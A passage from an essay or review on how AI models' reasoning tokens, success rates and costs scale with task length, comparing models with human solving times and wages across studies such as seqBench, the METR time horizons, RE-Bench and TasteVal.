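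A falling hazard also affects the case for splitting a task. *on economics of a s i agents* argues that giving the pieces to several agents is worse than having one agent retry the whole task, because each new agent starts with a high risk of failure. This is true only if nobody checks the pieces. For an eight-hour task with a one-hour half-life and a κ of 0.6, eight agents with an hour's work each would all succeed only 0.4% of the time, compared with 9% for a single agent. But if someone checks each piece and repeats the failures, the job takes 16 hours of work on average, compared with about 89 for retrying the whole task.

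### Whether the hazard really falls

Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that the hazard falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half of all one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. With a constant hazard in each group, its chances on two-hour tasks are 64% and 4%, an average of 34%. A single constant hazard would predict 25%. The hazard appears to fall because most attempts that survive the first hour are at easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

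Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence of a falling hazard, but did find signs of a rising one for several leading models. This interpretation assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao's own experiments suggest that this assumption can fail. Each problem gave the model a starting number to multiply and add to repeatedly, using values from lists in the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B attempted 24-step and 48-step versions of 100 problems, eight times each. Both versions had the same first 24 steps, and the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96 steps.

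The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. A checkpoint may therefore make the next steps easier as well as saving earlier work, but the model needs an intermediate result that is known to be correct.

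### Accuracy in longer mazes

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) shows how accuracy falls as a problem needs more steps in a row. Models read descriptions of mazes, in sentences such as "Key 5 is in room E4", and were asked for the shortest route to a goal. Some doors were locked, so the model had to fetch keys first. A maze's logical depth is the number of actions in the correct solution. In the main experiment, each maze had 40 by 40 rooms and two keys, and the models attempted 40 mazes at each depth, five times each.

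Success fell roughly exponentially with depth. Ramezanali and colleagues fitted

chance of success = e^(−L/L₀),

where L is the logical depth and L₀ is a constant for each model. L₀ was 1.6 actions for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and 85.7 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These values correspond to half-lives of about 1 and 59 actions. GPT-5 showed the same pattern of decline. On a 200-action maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash would succeed about 10% of the time and need about 10 attempts on average, if its errors were independent.

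But the risk of error at each step did not look fixed. A mistake at step 5 was much more likely in an 80-step maze than in a 20-step one, as in Zhao's experiments. If early steps are riskier in long mazes, then either the later steps are safer or the exponential decline is only a rough fit. The half-life therefore usefully summarizes how often a model succeeds at each depth, but it does not explain how the failures happen.

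Lower accuracy does not always come with more reasoning effort, as measured by token use. Requiring more keys generally raised token use and lowered accuracy. Adding irrelevant facts to the description added no steps to the solution. It cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from over 70% to about 20%, but the model's token use hardly changed.

### The fewest tokens a task can need

Better training can reduce mistakes and unnecessary checks, but some tasks require a minimum amount of reasoning however well a model is trained. Tomlinson and colleagues proved such minimums for a simplified language model called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Wherever the model's text is cut in two, a BAPO can use everything after the cut to write its next token. From before the cut, it can use only a short summary, written without knowledge of what follows, and a few individual tokens that it looks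 up. In the version used for the proofs, the limits on the summary's size and the number of tokens stay the same however long the text is.

The counting, number-matching and network tasks given to GPT-5.2 all require a BAPO, a simplified model of a transformer, to write a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. The proofs show that if a BAPO writes too few tokens, there are two inputs with different answers that give it the same information at every step. It then writes the same reasoning for both and gets one of them wrong.

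GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly linearly, which matches this pattern, and its accuracy was near perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more tokens. With 101 items, it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the number-matching and counting tasks, and its accuracy on counting fell to about 75%. The minimum is therefore a poor predictor of a particular model's efficiency.

Some tasks need much less reasoning. If each entry in a list gives the position of the next one to read, a BAPO can follow the chain with one token per jump, however long the list is. On simpler tasks, such as finding the largest number, the real models were almost always right without reasoning. When reasoning was on, their token use levelled off as the input grew.

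Other tasks may need an explosive number of tokens even when the model makes no mistakes. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that a computer can simulate a language model fairly quickly, so a model that solved a problem in few tokens would be a fast method for solving it. For NP-hard problems, the number of tokens must therefore eventually grow faster than any power of the input size, unless P = NP. That would mean every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. This limit applies to the hardest cases as inputs become very large. Ordinary cases may be much easier, as the roughly linear results on Tents puzzles suggest.

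These limits apply to reasoning in text. A model can avoid counting the ones in tokens by writing and running a short program to count them.

### Whether rechecking makes effort explode

In February 2025, Rafael Harth argued in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* that long chains of reasoning would remain a serious obstacle. One wrong step ruins a chain, and the new reasoning models dealt with this by checking their conclusions and trying again. In the discussion afterward, Harth predicted that difficulty would grow exponentially with the length of an argument, partly because DeepSeek's model kept rechecking work it had already got right.

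One reader replied that R1's training had not rewarded short reasoning. A student who finishes a three-hour exam in one hour might sensibly spend the other two checking every answer. R1's checking would likewise show only that the model faced no penalty for using extra tokens.

Rechecking alone does not produce exponential growth. If a check takes as long as a step, a model that checks every step three times uses about four times as many tokens, whatever the argument's length. Even if it rereads the whole argument so far after every step, a 100-step argument takes 5,050 step-readings, so growth is only quadratic. Exponential growth requires something closer to the restart formula, in which a mistake sends the model back to the beginning and longer arguments almost always contain a mistake.

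Later results mostly support the reply. On the same algebra problem, gpt-oss-120b used far shorter reasoning than R1, which suggests that much of R1's reasoning was avoidable. R1's token use was also roughly linear on the Tents puzzles it solved, even though it often rechecked its work.

Harth also expected models to gain reliable steps roughly one at a time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a reason to expect larger jumps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

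H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy this rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. The same paper finds that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over long tasks, so these numbers are only a guide. But they show that a small improvement in accuracy per step can let a model complete a chain many times longer.

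Harth's argument is stronger for reasoning that nobody can easily check, such as deciding which research direction to pursue or inventing a new concept. In the post, this is a separate and harder problem. The experiments above used mazes, disks and arithmetic, where every step has a definite right answer. The benefit of checking shrinks quickly as the checks become less reliable. A model with a one-hour half-life that checks its work every 15 minutes, but catches only half of its faulty stretches, would extend its half-life to just under two hours.

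## Comparing models with people problem by problem

Cognitive scientists compare reasoning effort in models and people by giving both the same problems and checking whether those that take people longer also lead the model to write more tokens. In most of these experiments they do, at least roughly. But nearly all the results are correlations, which do not show whether a model's effort grows as fast as a person's.

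### The method

A researcher collects several dozen problems of one kind, such as additions or logic puzzles. Volunteers solve them while a computer records their response times, and a reasoning model gets the same problems with similar instructions. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, MIT researchers counted the model's tokens instead of timing it, because its running time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes.

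Each problem then has an average human time and a token count. The researcher takes the logarithm of both, as for a log-log plot. The correlation r between the two logarithms is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

A within-task correlation uses the problems of a single task and tests whether the model writes more on a hard addition problem than on an easy one. A cross-task correlation uses the average over each task's problems as one point and tests whether the model writes more on logic than on arithmetic.

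Problem length alone can make people's times correlate with the length of models' reasoning, since people need more time to read long problems and models may write more about them. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between problem length and the time people took. Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which remove the part of each quantity that problem length predicts and correlate what remains.

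### The first results

The best-known experiment of this kind is by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, who published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in November 2025. They used seven tasks:

- arithmetic in digits
- arithmetic in words
- syllogisms, in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two premises
- formal logic
- relational reasoning, such as working out an order from a few comparisons
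- intuitive reasoning about short stories
- ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid

For DeepSeek's R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives the within-task range as 0.34 to 0.89. For both people and models, arithmetic took the least effort and ARC puzzles the most. De Varda and colleagues found similar results with five other open reasoning models.

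The within-task figure is more informative, although it is lower. A correlation of 0.57 means token counts account for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of human time. The cross-task figure comes from only seven points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to above 0.99. A high cross-task correlation is also easier to achieve, because a model that recognized the type of task and always wrote the usual number of tokens for that type could have a cross-task correlation near 1 and a within-task correlation of 0.

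### Correlation and slope

Two models can both have a perfect correlation with human time and still have very different effort exponents. The token counts below are invented.

| Average human time | Model A | Model B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds | 200 | 200 |
| 40 seconds | 400 | 3,200 |
| 160 seconds | 800 | 51,200 |
| 640 seconds | 1,600 | 819,200 |

On logarithmic scales, each model's points lie exactly on a straight line, so both correlations are 1. But when human time quadruples, model A's tokens double (an exponent of 0.5) and model B's increase 16-fold (an exponent of 2). If the lines continued to a problem that takes a person eight hours, model A would use about 11,000 tokens and model B about 1.7 billion.

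The slope of a fitted line is

b = r × (standard deviation of log tokens / standard deviation of log human time).

A correlation of 0.57 gives an exponent of 0.57 if the two standard deviations are equal, and 1.71 if the standard deviation for tokens is three times as large. A study that reports only the correlation leaves out the ratio of standard deviations, which is needed to calculate how fast effort grows. De Varda and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can calculate the slopes.

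Noise in token counts lowers the correlation (r) but does not bias the slope, while noise in human times lowers both. Arthur estimated the reliability of the average human times at 0.86, so a slope fitted to those times would be about 86% of its true value.

The slope within tasks can also differ from the slope across tasks. Suppose an easy task has two problems that take people 2 and 8 seconds, and a model uses 100 and 200 tokens on them. A hard task has two problems that take people 20 and 80 seconds, and the model uses 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. The exponent is 0.5 within each task. Between the tasks, typical human time rises tenfold and typical token use rises a hundredfold, so the exponent is 2. Although every correlation is perfect, a forecaster could not tell from either exponent what would happen on a harder version of the second task.

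These experiments also cover a narrow range of difficulty. Arthur's volunteers spent less than 14 seconds on the average problem. Even a well-measured slope over seconds and minutes would be weak evidence about tasks that take people days.

### Whether longer reasoning improves the answers

In 2026 the journal that published the MIT study, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, printed three letters criticizing it and three replies.

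In the letter *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra tokens help. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b six of the seven tasks and varied its reasoning from none to the "high" setting. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They argue that if the model used tokens as people use time, less reasoning should have made it less accurate.

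People took longer to add two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, but the model used a similar number of tokens for both.

The accuracy result suggests that the model's native effort was far above its required effort on most of these tasks. The native curve is still valid, since customers pay for unnecessary tokens too. But it is less useful for forecasting, because a developer might flatten it by training the model to write less, without making the model more capable.

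The result may not hold for harder tasks, such as AISI's simulated network attack. Reasoning models get nearly all of the arithmetic right, so more tokens can barely improve their accuracy.

Other evidence suggests that models write a lot they do not need. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had almost no effect on open models' answers to math questions. The models did nearly as well when the researchers removed half of the steps.

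Vankov and colleagues suggest that the correlation arises because models copy a pattern in their training data, where harder problems have longer worked solutions. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It examined distilled models, which learn by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. R1, the stronger model, had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times, while the distilled models averaged 0.34. If copying long solutions were enough to produce the correlation, the distilled models should have come closer to R1. However, the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

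### Whether similar effort means similar reasoning

The other two letters objected to drawing conclusions about how models reason. Marin Dujmović compared birds with cars to argue that two systems can behave similarly but work differently inside. Yueqing Hu argued that a model's written reasoning may help it produce the next words without representing the computation that leads to the answer.

*Performative Thinking?* (2025) supports Hu's doubts about using length as a measure. The researchers trained small models from scratch on the recorded steps of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path, which let them calculate how much work each problem should take. The length of the models' reasoning was only loosely related to that amount of work.

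Hu and Wang summarize the replies, though Hu is a party to the dispute. De Varda and colleagues accepted that the correlation does not show that people and models use the same procedure. They described the correlation as a similarity in how much effort problems demand, which still needs an explanation. They also argued that written reasoning can measure effort even if it is not an accurate record of the computation, and that people's descriptions of their own thinking are imperfect too.

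A reply to Vankov and colleagues pointed to arithmetic problems that differ in one respect at a time, such as whether the solver has to carry a digit. The versions that took people longer also took the model more tokens. The reply argued that the model gives long answers even to trivial problems such as 2 + 2 because it writes a minimum amount for any problem.

The dispute about mechanisms does not invalidate an effort curve, but it makes extending the curve to longer problems harder to justify. If we knew that people and models needed more effort for the same underlying reason, we would have some basis for expecting the relationship to continue, but a correlation with an unknown cause does not give us one.

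### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang then tested whether the match with human times depends on a model's reasoning effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the MIT tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles.

The correlations hardly changed between the three settings. Across tasks, they were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. Within tasks, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the model and task, but for any one task they stayed nearly the same from setting to setting. Statistical tests favored no effect but were inconclusive, with only 12 pairs of correlations in each comparison.

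Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns in training how to divide its effort between problems, and that the setting only caps that effort. This may be true, but the stable correlations are weak evidence for it. The setting barely affected token use on arithmetic, so the correlation there was unlikely to change much. Even a large change in effort can leave the correlation the same. If the high setting had doubled every token count, or even squared it, r would have been identical, although squaring would have doubled the effort exponent.

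The experiment therefore does not show that the slope stays the same at different settings. On the Tents puzzle, o3-mini's slope became steeper at a higher setting. Hu and Wang plotted average human times and token counts on two separately scaled axes, which can make the curves look alike even if one rises much faster.

Their arithmetic comparisons are more useful. They checked four changes that make arithmetic harder for people:

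- subtracting instead of adding
- carrying a digit
- using three numbers instead of two
- using two-digit numbers instead of one-digit numbers

Across two models, two ways of writing the problems and three effort settings, the harder problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. The comparisons were not all independent, because the three settings produced such similar token counts on arithmetic.

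Carrying a digit slowed people significantly when the problem was written in digits but not when it was written in words. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, showed the same pattern in its token use. A model that only wrote more whenever a problem looked hard would be unlikely to show this pattern.

The results are compatible with the finding by Vankov and colleagues that one-digit and two-digit additions took similar numbers of tokens, because Hu and Wang counted the direction of each difference, so even a very small increase would count. An effort curve depends on the size of the increase.

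### Guessing explanations and judging made-up words

Arthur tested abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. A problem might say that someone works at a renaissance fair and that the performers later had to make something look like part of the act. The solver must choose between two explanations, one being that the person's phone rang during a performance.

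Arthur chose this task because each problem involves two short everyday explanations, whose form gives little indication of how difficult the problem is. Some syllogisms, by contrast, have a recognizably difficult structure, so a model could learn to write more about them without doing more work.

The experiment used 160 problems and 120 people, each of whom solved 40. After Arthur removed the effect of problem length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for V3, a non-reasoning model told to think step by step. That difference was not statistically significant, so this experiment gives little evidence that training a model to reason produces the correlation.

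Even the best of these correlations leaves most of the variation in human times unexplained. The token counts of gpt-oss-120b explained 30% of it, or about 35% of the variation that was not noise.

Some of the remaining gap comes from running each model only once. When Arthur ran each problem 25 times on gpt-oss-20b, with some randomness in its choice of words, and averaged the token counts, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.23 to 0.32. Researchers already average over many people to reduce noise. The single runs had used no randomness, so the comparison changed both the number of runs and the randomness, but Arthur attributes most of the gain to reduced noise.

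People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems R1 solved and 47.8% on those it got wrong. The second figure is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the problems R1 failed may have had doubtful official answers.

The match largely disappeared in an experiment with invented words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of 50 problems in Italian, each of which 60 people had answered. In one set, people saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they matched an invented word to one of two real words.

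The researchers calculated eight correlations between token use and human time, covering two reasoning models, two sets of instructions and both sets of problems. Only one, 0.28 for OpenAI's o4-mini, was statistically significant. If there were no relationship, eight independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. R1's correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.21.

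This does not rule out a modest relationship. With 50 problems, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time. The models were also inconsistent. R1 gave the same answer in all three runs on only 32% to 52% of problems, depending on the experiment and the instructions.

This may be because the task involves little step-by-step work. The experiment asked people which word seemed intuitively closer in meaning, and more reasoning may not help with that. If so, token counts would follow human time only on problems that both people and models solve in steps.

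### What happens on failed attempts

A correlation across problems also doesn't show how long people and models continue when they are not succeeding. Han-yu Wang (not Hu's co-author Tianhong Wang) studied this with the MIT data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). The analysis covered six open reasoning models and three of the tasks, with the most detail on 400 ARC puzzles.

On those puzzles, models tended to write more when people took longer, though the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. But the models' failed attempts were much longer than their successful ones, while people's failed attempts were slightly shorter.

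Wang measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the data. A positive value means that failed attempts were longer than successful ones. The last column of the table compares success and failure on the same problem. It is negative if the link between success and longer attempts is stronger in people than in models.

| Task | Models' d | People's d | Difference after controlling for the problem |
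|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC puzzles | 1.47 to 3.13 | −0.10 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 0.59 to 1.42 | 0.07 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | 0.82 to 1.96 | −0.31 | −0.97 |

The ARC range covers the four models with enough data for a reliable comparison.

Controlling for the problem is important because hard problems take longer and also cause more failures. Overall, the models' failed attempts at ARC puzzles were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, but when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, failed attempts were only about 26% longer. For people, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones on the same puzzle, a difference that barely showed in the overall averages.

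The figure of −0.66 comes from a joint analysis of people and models and is in natural logarithms (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). It means the ratio of successful to failed effort was about half as large for models as for people.

The relational reasoning result is much less certain. Each model made only five to eight mistakes. When Wang analyzed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. The models' successful attempts were shorter only in the joint analysis.

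People probably give up on some puzzles when they see little chance of progress. The quickest quarter of their failed ARC attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter, so some people stopped early while others worked hard and still failed. Wang's explanation is that it makes sense to continue as long as the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the extra effort. A model may continue longer because it overestimates its chance of progress, or because its training penalized additional text only slightly or even rewarded it.

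On ARC puzzles, the failed reasoning also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful reasoning of the same length. On relational problems, it was more repetitive.

Wang had only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. It cannot show whether a model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same puzzle on another try. Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs, which would also show whether long attempts improve the chance of success.

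The models failed most of the ARC puzzles. The four models with enough data solved between 5% and 20% of the puzzles on which Wang could score their answers. The correlations with human time on this task therefore mostly reflect how long the models reasoned before giving a wrong answer.

Mixing successes and failures can also change the effort exponent. Suppose the number of tokens a model uses when it succeeds is exactly proportional to the time people take when they succeed. Hard puzzles take ten times as long to solve as easy ones, and both people and the model solve 90% of the easy puzzles and 10% of the hard ones. As in Wang's data, people's successes take 27% longer than their failures, and the model's failures take 26% longer than its successes.

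If the researcher averages all attempts, human time rises only 8.3-fold from the easy puzzles to the hard ones, because most people give up early on hard puzzles. The model's token use rises 12-fold, so the exponent appears to be 1.18 instead of 1. Using only successful attempts gives the correct exponent in this example, though on real puzzles it can make the curve too shallow.

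## Comparing models with people by cost and time

Plotting models and people together requires units that apply to both. The horizontal axis can be the hours a skilled person needs for a task, as in METR's time horizon, and the vertical axis can be money or elapsed time. With money on the vertical axis, the plot shows how a model's cost compares with a person's pay for the same task, and whether the ratio grows on longer tasks, which a correlation with response times doesn't show.

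### The human line

On these axes, the curve for people is a straight line. If a person earns w dollars an hour, a task that takes D hours costs

E = w·D.

For the line showing human cost, the effort exponent is 1 and the height is the hourly wage. Ryan Greenblatt, who set out this comparison for Redwood Research in February 2026, points out that the exponent is 1 by definition, because task length is the time people take and a two-hour task therefore costs twice as much as a one-hour task. The line doesn't show how well people handle long tasks. It is useful only as a baseline, because a model whose curve runs parallel to it costs the same fraction of human pay at every length.

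A task's measured length can depend heavily on how length is defined. Greenblatt defines it as the time in which a randomly chosen person from a reference group would have a 50% chance of completing the task, while METR averages the times of the people who succeeded. Suppose 40% of people finish a task in about eight hours and the rest never finish. METR's method would count this as an eight-hour task, but it has no length under Greenblatt's definition because the chance of success never reaches 50%.

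### What the human line hides

The line leaves out the cost of failure. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their human participants in the same way as for models and got about 1.5 hours, although participants were paid for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure too low because of how it paid participants, but an employer would also have to pay for failed attempts. About half the attempts at 1.5-hour tasks succeeded, so each success would take about two attempts, or three hours of pay. At 12 hours, more than a fifth succeeded, so each success would take up to five attempts, or 60 hours of pay. A task eight times as long would therefore cost up to 20 times as much, an exponent of up to about 1.4. This assumes that failures take as long as successes and that each new person has the same chance of success. If a model's costs include its failed attempts, this steeper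 line is the fairer comparison.

Comparisons with people's actual success rates depend heavily on how hard those people tried. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which the success curves of Claude and METR's participants cross. The crossing point in the title is more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes.

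Greenblatt also assumes that one person does the whole task. Four people might finish a 40-hour job in 12 hours each, including time spent coordinating. At $100 an hour per person, the job would cost $4,800 instead of $4,000 but take less than a third of the time. Using a team can therefore flatten the human curve for elapsed time while raising the one for cost.

People also learn as they work. METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One spent about 70 hours on their first record-setting change, mostly learning the code and the submission process. Their last record-setting change took about ten minutes, though they called that unrepresentative. A single line at a fixed wage cannot show that the early hours made the later ones more productive.

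The human figures for the longest tasks are also mostly estimates. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

### The shape Greenblatt expects for models

Redwood Research's plots use invented data to show the expected curves for models alongside the human line. Compared with an effort curve, the axes are swapped, with budget on the horizontal axis and time horizon on the vertical, so a curve that levels off in these plots would bend upward on an effort curve.

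On short tasks, Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length, though the slope need not be exactly 1. Larger tasks need more output, and a software project needs at least as many tokens as a concise version of its code. A math problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single token, but Greenblatt expects roughly proportional growth there too.

A model's cost is proportional to task length up to a certain length, then rises faster. A more capable model would stay proportional for longer tasks and cost slightly less within that range.

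The curve beyond that range depends on the task. On some tasks, no budget would get the model any further. In areas where software can check the answer, such as formal proofs or making code run faster, the model can keep trying. Greenblatt suggests that in some of these areas there may be a large range where eight times the computation doubles the time horizon. That figure, an exponent of 3, is illustrative rather than measured.

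### Working out the crossover

Suppose a model costs $2 on a one-hour task and a person charges $100 an hour. The table compares their costs if the model's exponent stays at 1 or at 3.

| Task length | Person | Model, exponent 1 | Share of human cost | Model, exponent 3 | Share of human cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | $100 | $2 | 2% | $2 | 2% |
| 2 hours | $200 | $4 | 2% | $16 | 8% |
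| 4 hours | $400 | $8 | 2% | $128 | 32% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $16 | 2% | $1,024 | 128% |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $32 | 2% | $8,192 | 512% |

With an exponent of 1, the model stays at 2% of human cost however long the task is. With an exponent of 3, it becomes more expensive than the person at about seven hours. Setting the two costs equal, a·D^b = w·D, gives the crossover for any exponent above 1:

D = (w/a)^(1/(b − 1)).

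Here w/a is 100/2, or 50, so with an exponent of 3 the crossover is the square root of 50, or 7.1 hours. With an exponent of 2 it would be 50 hours, and with an exponent of 1.5 it would be 2,500 hours, more than a working year. Uncertainty about the exponent matters far more than uncertainty about the price. At an exponent of 3, a tenfold price cut would move the crossover from about 7 hours to 22.

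The cost curve Greenblatt expects puts the crossover at longer tasks, because cost rises steeply only after the range in which it is proportional to task length. Suppose that range ends at four hours, where the model still costs 2% of human pay, and cost then rises with an exponent of 3. The model's cost would match human pay at about 28 hours. Doubling the proportional range to eight hours would double the crossover to 57 hours, while halving the model's price instead would move it only to 40 hours.

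The $2 also leaves out the cost of checking the work. Kwa and colleagues found that the staff who maintained METR's code took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge a model's solution. At $100 an hour, each review costs almost $6, three times the $2 for running the model. If half the solutions are wrong, a success takes two attempts and two reviews on average and costs about $16. That is still far below the $100 for an hour of a newcomer's time. But some fixes that took METR's contractors more than an hour took a maintainer five minutes, or about $8. For someone who knows the code well, reviewing the model's attempts could cost more than making the fix.

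### What models have cost on METR's tasks

In early data from Kwa and colleagues, more than 80% of the models' successful runs cost less than 10% of what a person would have cost. They valued human time at $143.61 an hour, based on the pay of a mid-level Google engineer. They concluded that there was plenty of room to spend more on inference. The comparison leaves out failed runs, which a customer would also have to pay for.

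Ord's essay on the costs of AI agents gives less favorable figures, based on the budget a model needs to reach a given time horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 per hour at two hours. The total cost rises from about $10 to $240, growing roughly as the horizon to the power of 3.3. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, more than a person would.

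These figures overstate the cost of a typical task. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the budget must cover those, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. In METR's data, the median successful GPT-5 run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, less than 1% of what a person would be paid at METR's wage. The GPT-5 and o3 figures also used the prices of o1, an older model. Ord's curve is better evidence about the cost of extending a time horizon than about the cost of an ordinary task within it.

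### Giving people and models the same budget

Cost per task is hard to compare when people and models succeed at different rates. Researchers can instead give both the same budget on an open-ended problem and compare their scores.

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning problems. One was to shorten the running time of a training script, and another was to repair a language model whose internal word representations had been scrambled. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

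Running an agent twice may not double its gain, even if it does better than a person on a small budget. METR explains why with a model based on picking apples, in which each apple is a possible improvement. An agent can reach only some of the apples because it can find only certain kinds of improvement. It picks these quickly, and further runs find little that is new. People start more slowly but can reach more of the apples.

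RE-Bench's scores are now out of date. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average human score after about eight hours. OpenAI's o1 reached it in 7% of attempts, and o3, released a few months later, reached it in 40%.

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. METR estimated this horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun, using contributors' accounts and an AI model's estimates of the work involved. Each 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of human labor, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The linear relationship between human spending and improvement is therefore an empirical estimate here rather than true by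 definition, although METR doubts that it would stay linear over a wider range.

METR then had six models try to improve on a recent record, spending up to $10,000 per run. Repeated timing to rule out noise showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, equal to about 22 hours of a researcher's pay.

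The result depends heavily on the value placed on human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost may well be above $2,500. The contributors reported spending an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, but one of them also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking about and discussing ideas, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. The models' improvements were also less useful than the timings suggest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, partly because some of the rest were narrowly tailored to the contest's target. However, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs,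 and METR expects a better setup to reduce that cost.

The comparison was more favorable to models on new problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and 24 human experts choose machine learning experiments. Each had 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and up to 120 hours of elapsed time, and the same AI agent wrote the code for all of them. Measured against the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it typically needed less than half the GPU time to reach the same score.

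The model and the experts had equal budgets of GPU time, but the experts cost more. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. For the same money, the model could have made about 32 attempts for each expert attempt.

Newer models also keep improving their results for longer. Failure to do so was the main weakness of the agents on RE-Bench. Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21% of GPT-5 runs improved their result after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1 runs.

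The NanoGPT and TasteVal results probably differ partly because NanoGPT had less easy progress left. Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal's new problems, but on NanoGPT it started from the contest's 78th record, which already included many improvements by people and some by AI agents. TasteVal also gives quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts had the scores while they worked.

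Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. If a model never succeeds, its cost per success has no upper limit, however cheap its tokens are.

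### Speed is a separate comparison

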